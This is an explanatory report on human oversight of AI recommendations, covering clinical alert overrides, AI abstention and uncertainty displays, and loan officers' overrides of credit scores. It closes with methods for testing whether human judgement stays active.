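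An alert can also be correct but useless. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts at a German hospital were correct in content, but many did not matter for the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. Designers should therefore count an AI warning as useful only if it could change what someone does.

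Clinicians may also know something the alert leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already taken such painkillers but, by the published counts, only 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would do so again. If that reasoning is sound, the software should take earlier use into account. If it isn't, the alert should explain why.

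### Thinning out the alerts

Hospitals that show fewer alerts save time, but clinicians don't necessarily pay much more attention to those that remain. In January 2014, a Baltimore hospital stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but clinicians cancelled only 7.4% of those orders, up from 5.3%.

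Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, acceptance of duplicate-order alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. One possible reason is that the hospital kept the duplicate alerts as they were, and these made up 77% of single alerts after the change. They appeared even for drugs that staff commonly reorder more than once a day, so clinicians still saw many alerts they had good reason to dismiss.

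These figures also count an alert as ignored when the doctor kept the order but watched the patient more closely. A trial in Dutch intensive care units, which the 2024 review describes, instead measured which drugs patients received. The units showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, and patients received 12% to 14% fewer of them. Staff also properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations that patients still received. Four of the nine units had not used such alerts before, so part of the benefit may come from adding a few good alerts rather than removing poor ones.

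Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a larger cut in alerts. Staff time spent on them fell by more than half, from 143 to 65 hours a month, and the hospital saw no evidence that clinicians were slower to call for more urgent care. In at least one case, clinicians were already acting on the problem and the alerts were getting in their way. The hospital was reporting on its own project.

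Some hospitals rank their alerts by severity. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that set off mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that set off warnings and 1% of those that set off reminders. The levels covered different problems, so the labels alone don't explain the gap. Staff saw more than 52,000 reminders, about 100 for every prescription the reminders stopped. A hospital could move such reminders to a list that doctors open when they want it, as the German hospital did with some of its alerts.

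The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) advises hospitals to limit interaction alerts to severe risks and to track override rates. The intensive care figures show why hospitals should also check a sample of the overrides.

Even alerts that change prescribing may not protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The combined estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a useful benefit or some harm.

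### Unusual cases and stated uncertainty

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite two studies from 2021 on cases that differ from an AI's training data. Chiang and Yin found that laypeople without instructions seemed to rely on a model *more* in such cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people decided better when the system told them a case was unusual. These results suggest that people need help to notice unusual cases. But such warnings are only as reliable as the outlier detector that triggers them, and the popular detection methods have serious weaknesses.

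An AI can also show how sure it is. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* summarises research on language models that highlight doubtful passages or express doubt in words. Only some of these signals helped people rely on the models appropriately.

People can misjudge an AI's advice even when it comes with an accurate confidence figure. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed written cases with a simulated AI that gave a confidence percentage with each answer. The percentages were accurate, so answers with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover cases in which the doctor had first given a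 different answer from the AI's. Every doctor saw the percentages, so the experiment doesn't show how much the percentages helped, but doctors still relied on a general impression of the AI.

### When the AI abstains

A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". An AI can be designed to abstain on uncertain cases and leave them to a person. Designers then have to decide whether to tell that person that the AI abstained and whether to show its best guess anyway.

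Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested both choices with wildlife photographs in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 laypeople whether an animal was present in each of 80 photographs on which an AI had abstained, selected so that the AI's guess was right for half. Participants saw some photographs with a message that the AI had deferred to a human, some with its guess, some with both and some with neither.

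People judging photographs were right 58.4% of the time with no information from the AI and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this message made people concentrate harder because it implied that the photograph was difficult. If so, the effect might fade for someone who sees only deferred cases.

Showing the guess made people less accurate overall. Compared with no message, a guess on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If these effects held elsewhere, the AI would have to be right on more than 63% of the cases it handed over for showing the guess to improve average accuracy. This AI was right on about 58% of all the photographs on which it abstained, so hiding the guess would probably have been better in real use too.

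When an AI abstains from a hard case, the case is no easier for the person who has to decide it. Without seeing the AI's guess, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, no better than chance. A hospital whose AI hands over difficult scans needs someone who can read them, or a further test that can settle the question.

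Abstention can also leave experts with a lot of work. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a system for classifying images from inside the body. In one test on images of the digestive tract, its accuracy rose from 68.3% on all images to 85.2% on the quarter it classified with the most certainty. If it abstained on the rest, experts would have to read three quarters of the images. Even in the quarter left to the system, it detected only 61% of the abnormal images, so a doctor could not safely assume that an image was normal because the system had not abstained.

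### Sources and contradictions

Sources help people notice a language model's wrong answers, while explanations tend to make them harder to notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested 308 American adults on difficult factual questions, using both right and wrong answers from the model. The table gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

| Shown with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
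|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the model was right, sources helped too, but explanations helped more. By these figures, people using a model that is right on 90% of questions would be right 74.2% of the time with both sources and explanations, and 69.2% with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the model's errors were probably harder to spot than usual.

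Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% of the time when they did not, though people who open sources may also be more careful in general. A designer could put the relevant passage next to the answer, so that people can check the answer without a click.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 69.7% of participants accepted it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and all three supported wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject if software pointed out every contradiction.

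### Choosing the moment

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether warnings work better when they appear only to users who need them. Each group had either 30 laypeople, who answered science questions, or 20 doctors, who diagnosed patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

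When a participant's trust was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason report that this reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% at those moments, among both laypeople and doctors. The combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, so the improvement wasn't cancelled out by people rejecting more right answers. When trust was below 5, an explanation supporting the AI's answer reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Participants who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, which may account for part of that effect.

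Showing explanations constantly worked less well than timing them. Constant supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate. When laypeople used an overconfident AI, constant counter-explanations led to worse decisions at moments of high trust than no counter-explanations. This looks like alert fatigue, but the timed explanations were both rarer and better targeted, so the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and targeting.

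The researchers tested pauses only on laypeople answering science questions. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final choice reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not make them noticeably more willing to accept its right answers.

Timed explanations also worked with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. Laypeople with high trust accepted 42.4% of the wrong answers that contradicted them, down from 56.4% without the explanations. Laypeople with low trust rejected 44.4% of the right answers that contradicted them, down from 65.1%.

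This method would be difficult to use on a ward. Participants rated their trust after every case, which busy doctors are unlikely to do, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour were not accurate enough to replace the ratings. Participants also learned the right answer each time, but a doctor may wait weeks to find out, or never find out. High trust in an AI is also not evidence that its current answer is wrong. The simulated AIs were right only 64% or 71% of the time. With a much more accurate AI, high trust would often be justified, and most counter-explanations would be arguments against correct answers.

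Showing supporting reasons to sceptics and opposing reasons to believers also raises an ethical problem, because the system is choosing evidence according to how it predicts people will react. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system estimates their trust. A hospital could go further and let doctors open both sets of reasons at any time, using the trust estimate only to decide which set to show first.

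The timing of a warning also matters. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors in training assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of cases where the estimate was wrong but the doctor classified the image correctly, the doctor still changed the patient's treatment or follow-up to match the estimate. A warning shown only while the doctor reads the image may therefore come too early. It should still be visible when she decides on treatment or follow-up.

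## Overrides in lending and other financial decisions

Banks have counted and classified overrides for decades. They also eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, which gives them an advantage over many hospitals. But they learn this only about people who got a loan, so it is hard to tell whether loan officers' overrides improve on a score or just depart from it.

### From a score to a recommendation

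A credit score sums up an applicant's record in one number, and a higher number usually means lower risk. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, describes how developers build one in *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its 2007 manual on credit card lending. They normally start with at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 refused applicants. They look for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as payment history, current debt or time with the same employer, then give points for each answer and add them up to get the score. Newer models may use machine learning instead of a table of points, but banks use the scores in much the same way.

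On its own, a score only ranks applicants. To turn it into a recommendation, the bank works out how often people with each score default and chooses a cutoff. If a good account earns g and a bad one loses L, lending at a given score is profitable when

good accounts per bad account > L / g

For example, if a bad account costs 40 times what a good one earns, the bank should lend down to the score at which there are 40 good accounts for every bad one.

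A cutoff can become wrong even while the model still ranks people correctly. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gives an example. At a score of 200, there were 60 good accounts for each bad one when the developers built the model, but only 30 later. Given the costs above, lending at 200 would have gone from profitable to unprofitable. This affects everyone with that score, so the bank should move the cutoff rather than rely on officers to override it case by case.

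Most banks add policy rules to credit scores. Some rules automatically approve applicants above one score, refuse those below another and send the rest to a loan officer. A rule may also refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. In this report, that rule is an exception, but bankers use the word for a loan they approved against their own policy.

### Approving below the cutoff and refusing above it

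A loan officer makes a low-side override by approving an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override by refusing one who scored above it. The OCC recommended measuring each type as a share of the applicants on that side of the cutoff.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans and 7,000 of them score above the cutoff. Officers refuse 350 of those 7,000 and approve 300 of the 3,000 below the cutoff, so the high-side override rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 10%. If the bank instead reported low-side overrides as a share of all its loans, the rate would be 4.3%, and its officers would appear to follow the score much more closely than they do.

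Some banks replace the single cutoff score with a band, such as 190 to 210, and have an analyst decide every case within it. They leave these cases out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted banks to count overrides from the top of the band, so that approving someone with a score of 200 would be a low-side override. Otherwise a bank could lower its override rate by widening the band.

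The OCC also distinguished three reasons for overrides. Informational overrides are based on facts the model lacks, policy overrides on special rules for certain applications, and intuitive overrides on "gut feeling". The bank should respond differently to each, as these invented examples show.

| Reason the officer gives | Type | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant has large savings that the score does not include | Informational; a rebutting defeater | Verify the savings, then consider approval |
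| The credit file includes another person's debts | Informational; an undercutting defeater | Correct the file and calculate a new score |
| The bank has special terms for newly qualified doctors | Policy; an exception | Apply the terms to all such applicants and track them as a group |
| "She seemed reliable" | Intuitive; no stated defeater | Ask what gave that impression, and reject the override if there is no answer |

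### A bank's override procedure

A bank should first decide who may override, for which loans and up to what amount. The officer then records a reason code for each override. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, advises lenders in *Model Management Best Practices* to remove vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous", because nobody can learn much from them.

Someone other than the officer who makes an override should approve it, preferably a person whose pay does not depend on the number of loans. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires a bank's risk managers to review overrides by its business lines before they take effect. This protects against officers who look for reasons to approve loans because they earn bonuses for approvals.

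A loan officer can get around controls on overrides by changing the data instead of the decision. If she enters a higher income, the applicant passes and the records show no override. *Rise of the Machines*, a study of car loans, cites work by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate such data. The Central Bank of Bahrain therefore requires banks to monitor altered inputs and excluded variables as well as overridden ratings.

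Banks also limit how often officers may override. The FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cutoff. But in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, another chapter of its manual, it treats a near-total lack of policy exceptions as a warning sign, since the policy may be too vague for any loan to break. When overrides are frequent and substantial, CBUAE instead requires the bank to recalibrate or replace the model. To find out whether the officers or the model are at fault, the bank needs to know the reasons for the overrides and which loans later defaulted.

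For the same reason, a limit works better as a trigger for review than as a quota. Under a quota, an officer who finds strong evidence for an applicant at the end of the month might have to refuse the loan because her colleagues have used up the month's overrides.

The last step is to track defaults separately for loans that officers approved by override. The bank should keep the reason code on the account even if the original reason no longer applies, or the comparison will gradually lose cases. It also has to wait before judging the results, because according to the OCC, a borrower's creditworthiness normally takes 18 to 24 months to become apparent.

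Even then, there may be too few overrides to draw a conclusion. With the costs assumed above, the invented bank breaks even when about 2.4% of loans default. If 9 of its 300 low-side overrides default, the observed rate is 3%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.6%. The bank therefore can't yet tell whether these overrides make or lose money, and estimates for any single officer or reason code would be even less certain.

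### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

Officers refused loans to 350 people despite their good scores, so there are no repayments to track for them. Suppose that if all 7,000 applicants above the cutoff got loans, 140 of them, or 2%, would default. The table compares officers who can recognise risky applicants with officers who choose no better than chance.

| | Skilled officers | Officers no better than chance |
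|---|---|---|
| Would have defaulted, among the 350 refused | 60 | 7 |
| Would have repaid, among the 350 refused | 290 | 343 |
| Default rate among the 6,650 approved | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Net effect of the refusals, in units of the profit on one good account | +2,110 | −63 |

The bank sees only the default rate among approved applicants. A rate of 1.2% could come from skilled officers or from an excellent model, because the bank doesn't know how many of the applicants its officers refused would have defaulted. If it credits the model and removes the officers, defaults could rise to 2%. This is one way overrides can seriously compromise later tests of a model, as the FDIC warns.

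The officers don't learn much either. If an officer approves a loan that goes bad, her name is on the file, but if she refuses someone who would have repaid, neither she nor her manager ever finds out. Refusing is therefore safer for her than for the bank, and years of experience may not make her any better at deciding whom to refuse.

Developers try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means assuming how refused applicants would have behaved. This can help them build a model, but it can't settle whether officers refuse the right people. If developers assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same score, they have already assumed that the officers knew nothing useful beyond the score.

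Lenders can get real evidence about applicants they would normally reject only by lending to some of them. The FDIC considers this too expensive to do just to improve a model, but some large lenders have tried it. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes creditors that approved every applicant for a brief period and gave low credit limits to those they would normally have refused.

Testing high-side overrides should cost less, because these applicants have already passed the cutoff. The invented bank could choose one in ten of the 350 at random, excluding suspected fraud, and lend to them anyway. It would expect about six defaults among the 35 if its officers were as skilled as in the table, and about one if they were choosing by chance. One year of results would be suggestive, and a few years of results would be fairly convincing.

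### Field evidence on discretion

Research from before the current wave of AI gave mixed results on whether discretion improves lending decisions. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) cites a 2013 study by Degryse and colleagues, in which loan officers' discretion helped predict defaults better than public information alone, and a 2011 study by Puri and colleagues, in which loans approved through discretion performed no differently from others. Lenders that allow discretion also differ in how they train, pay and supervise people, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret.

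Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. A neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time, and the system recommended a credit line. Half of the 428 suppliers got a slider, initially set to the recommended amount, which they could move to reflect their own expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation but could still lend more or less than that amount.

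After the change, deviations from the recommendations increased by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The suppliers with the slider moved credit between customers without lending more in total. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers.

The gain in credit quality came entirely from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms that did use social media, the two groups did equally well. Suppliers with the slider did worse on credit risk when they faced strong competition for a customer, but their later sales rose more. They may have accepted extra risk to win business. If so, a bank that judges overrides by defaults alone would mistake this kind of choice for a misjudgement of risk.

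The experiment was short and concerned trade credit. It compared more discretion with less, so it doesn't show how the model would have performed with no people involved. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* comes closer to that comparison. In a randomised experiment at a large American car lender, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones, people's results fell sharply while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The gap was wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

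More recent evidence comes from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. According to *The Value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the research, people made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have made them using AI recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well an owner runs a shop. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

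Encouraging officers to disagree can also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. These prompts probably would not have helped the clinicians who already rejected too much good advice.

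These studies suggest that a bank could refer applicants to its loan officers for missing information as well as for a borderline score. Many banks already refer applicants whose scores are close to the cutoff, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues that human judgement is indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases. But a case can be ambiguous either because the applicant's long, complete record indicates medium risk, or because the applicant has almost no record and the score is therefore a poor guide. The evidence for discretion is strongest when there is almost no record, because a loan officer can find out things that aren't in the model's data. When the record is complete, the officer mostly reconsiders the same data, and the car-loan experiment gives little reason to expect her to do this better than the model.

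### Favouritism and unequal treatment

People who can override a recommendation using private information can also use that discretion to help a friend or to trust people like themselves. Each override may have a plausible reason on file, so unfairness often shows only when the overrides are examined together.

The OCC told its examiners to look at overrides in particular. Examiners could compare people from one group whom officers had approved by override with people from a legally protected group who had similar scores but were refused. In the invented bank, suppose the 3,000 people below the cutoff are split equally between two ethnic groups with similar scores. If officers approve 200 from one group and 100 from the other, the low-side override rates are 13.3% and 6.7%. The gap does not prove discrimination, because more people in the first group may have had savings or collateral, but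 the bank needs to explain it.

The gap may also begin before any override. The OCC mentioned lenders who help one applicant improve an application but not another. If an officer asks only some applicants whether they have savings elsewhere, she will find informational defeaters only for them, and every resulting override will look well founded. The bank can reduce this risk by asking all applicants below the cutoff the same questions. Officers could still use private information, but they would have less room to choose who gets a second chance.

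A human check may also fail to remove discrimination that comes from the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, saw it grow to 300 through an investment, and decided how much to pay back. In the hiring task, applicants did sums for five minutes.

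The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict these results. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. Next, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Part of their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

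The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, their choices favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

The professionals therefore did not correct the AI's discrimination, and they added some of their own. Their preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. They often overrode the AI, but not in a way that removed the bias. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

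The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how an applicant's gender affected the grade. But this warning was not evidence that the AI had picked the weaker performer. The generic lending model was more accurate than the fair one, at 91.7% compared with 84.5%, though the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. People who are paid for picking good performers have little reason to act on such a warning. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

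A bank should therefore take gender and nationality out of the model instead of relying on officers to notice the influence of either. It should also monitor final decisions, since officers can reintroduce a bias that developers have removed. The experiment used small sums and invented choices, so real lenders might behave more carefully, but they would also face stronger pressure to make money.

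### Losing the knowledge to override

All these procedures assume that a loan officer could assess an applicant without the score. Buijsman and colleagues describe Wessel's 2023 study of financial professionals who used decision-support systems. As their reliance on AI grew, the professionals reported knowing less about their customers and financial data, and less about how to do their tasks without support.

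These are the professionals' own impressions, which may be wrong in either direction. Buijsman and colleagues also cite research by Dowling and Leech, which found that among auditors with similar experience, those who had mainly worked with support systems were less able to perform audit tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of automation in accounting, describes how growing reliance on automation made both workers and their organisation complacent, and warns that workers and managers may both fail to notice the resulting loss of skill.

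This gives a bank another reason to interpret override rates carefully. If the rate falls from 10% to 2% over five years, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped finding information that it lacks. If the reason codes show that informational overrides have become rare even for applicants with almost no credit history, the officers have probably stopped looking for such information.

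### What supervisors now ask for

American guidance on overrides became much less specific in 2026. SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter, had been the main text on how banks should test and control their models since 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new guidance does not mention overrides. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

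The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring the same day, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). That guidance's definitions of the two override rates are still useful but no longer official. The FDIC's notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), withdraws two earlier letters but does not list the credit card manual as withdrawn.

In *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), MathWorks argues that banks should not take the omission as permission to stop analysing overrides. It cites a footnote under which supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. MathWorks sells modelling software and so has a commercial interest in thorough testing, but its argument is sound, because a bank that keeps no record of its overrides would struggle to show that its officers treat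 similar applicants alike.

Other supervisors are more explicit. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to name the people who approve overrides of model-based ratings and to track how the overridden cases perform. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to document and justify each override and report overrides to senior management and the board. EU lenders have another reason to keep such records, because after the SCHUFA ruling it matters legally how heavily their officers rely on a score.

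The new American guidance also does not cover generative AI, AI agents or simple rule-based processes, which would include a rule that refuses a loan to everyone with a recent bankruptcy. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. For now, a bank that has a language model read applications and recommend decisions must work out its own rules for when loan officers may override it.

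## Testing whether judgement stays active

A bank can't tell from the override rate alone whether its loan officers are still using their judgement, so it also has to test them. People who are using their judgement should be able to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, give reasons the system did not supply, and still do the task without the system.

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A doctor may read scans well on her own but defer to the AI whenever it contradicts her. Another may explain every decision fluently but only by repeating reasons from the screen. An organisation therefore needs at least one measure for each ability.

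### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Team A overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. Team B overrides 6 wrong ones and 54 right ones.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Share of wrong recommendations overridden | 40% | 6% |
| Share of right recommendations overridden | 2.2% | 6% |
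| Share of overrides that were justified | 67% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 92.0% | 85.2% |

The last row assumes yes-or-no questions, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. The AI alone would be right 90% of the time, so Team A improves the decisions and Team B makes them worse. Team B overrides wrong and right recommendations at the same rate, so it would do as well by overriding 60 cases at random.

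Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues applied to the taking of advice, also works for overrides. The hit rate is now the share of wrong recommendations that a team overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of right ones it overrides. With z again standing for a position on the normal curve,

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

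Sensitivity measures how well a team tells wrong recommendations from right ones. Bias measures its general reluctance to override, and a positive figure means it is reluctant. Team A has a sensitivity of 1.76 and a bias of 1.13, while Team B has a sensitivity of zero and a bias of 1.55.

A bias of zero is not the goal. When nine recommendations in ten are right, people should want fairly strong evidence before they reject one. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for how strong. If only the costs of mistakes matter, a person should override when the evidence is more typical of a wrong recommendation than of a right one by a factor of at least

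(right recommendations / wrong recommendations) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

If both mistakes cost the same, the factor here is 9. Team A's figures imply that it overrides at a factor of about 7, which is close to ideal. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the factor falls to 0.9. With the same sensitivity, the team should then override about 83 of the wrong recommendations and 186 of the right ones. Its override rate would rise to 27%, and the total harm would fall by about 40%. (This calculation assumes that the strength of evidence follows normal curves of equal width, so the figures are rough.)

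A team that overrides the AI too rarely for the stakes may need only clearer instructions, whereas one with low sensitivity needs better evidence or more skill. The best bias also depends on the system. Berger and colleagues find that people should favour neither accepting nor overriding the AI's advice only when they and the AI are about equally accurate.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends reporting sensitivity and bias separately, because two designs can lead to equally accurate decisions while changing how much evidence people demand. It reports that when designs were built around hypotheses instead of recommendations, people demanded about as much evidence as they did without AI.

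### What a first answer adds

If people record an answer before they see the AI's, an organisation can also measure appropriate reliance. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) uses two measures that correspond to the rates in the formula for an advised person's accuracy. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's answer when it is right, which is the hit rate. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI's is wrong, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

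These measures help explain missed errors. Suppose Team A's members had the right answer at first in 70 of the 100 cases where the AI was wrong, and kept it in 40 of those. Their RSR is 57%. Of the 60 errors they missed, 30 are cases where they gave up a right answer, and showing the recommendation later might save some of those. In the other 30, they were wrong before they saw the recommendation, so they need more knowledge or better evidence.

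Neither measure covers cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake from the start. Because the two agree, only a later outcome or an outside review will reveal the error.

### Running the test

If getting a first answer from everyone would take too long, an organisation can ask for one in a random sample of cases. It then has to establish which recommendations were wrong. In finance and some parts of medicine, outcomes eventually show this. Elsewhere, a senior colleague has to review cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses. The reviewer should see neither the AI's answer nor the original decision, or the audit will repeat their mistakes.

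The review has to include acceptances. A reviewer who looked only at Team A's 60 overrides would learn that 40 were justified but not that the team had missed 60 errors. If she also reviewed a random 200 of its 940 acceptances, she should find about 13 missed errors, from which she would estimate about 61 among all the acceptances. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 100, so the team might be catching between 29% and 53% of the AI's errors. From one month's audit, she can identify a team like Team B but can't rank two fairly good teams.

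A reviewer can test whether people have reasons of their own by comparing each recorded reason with what was on the screen. A reason that repeats the system's top three factors may be a good one, but it isn't evidence of independent thought. If someone notes that the patient was confused that morning, or that the applicant's largest customer had just closed, and the screen didn't show it, they must have learned it from another source.

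Peh and colleagues use a stricter method in a job-skills test they are developing. Candidates do a piece of work with an AI, then answer questions about it with the AI switched off. In 155 simulated runs, the candidate simply handed in the AI's output. Only one run reached the passing standard, but another 85 produced correct and safe work. A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that anyone has exercised judgement, which is why the questions are needed. All this evidence comes from simulations, and the researchers' institute plans to sell the test. Still, a hospital could use the idea with little effort by closing the screen after a few randomly chosen decisions and asking the doctor which finding would have changed her mind.

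The time people spend on a recommendation is easy to record but hard to interpret, as the PRAIM reading times showed. It helps to compare the time spent on recommendations that turned out to be wrong with the time spent on those that were right. People who notice a problem should slow down, so equal times would suggest that they are missing the errors.

The test should take place under a normal workload, because a poor result may reflect the job rather than the person. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

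After a missed error, Gaube and colleagues' framework suggests asking whether the information that would have revealed the error was available, whether the person noticed it, and whether they interpreted it correctly. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish noticing a problem from being able to act on it. A nurse who saw that an alert was wrong but had no authority to cancel it doesn't need training in how to spot wrong alerts.

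An organisation should repeat these tests every few months, and again whenever the AI changes, since a new model makes different errors. It should also have the same people work through a set of cases before the AI is first installed. Few organisations will think of this in time, and without those results they can't tell later whether anyone has lost skill.

### Inserting known errors

The more accurate the AI, the longer it takes to collect enough of its errors for a test. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a doctor has to review about 2,000 to see 20 errors. If she catches 8 of those 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. An organisation can get an answer sooner by inserting errors it knows about.

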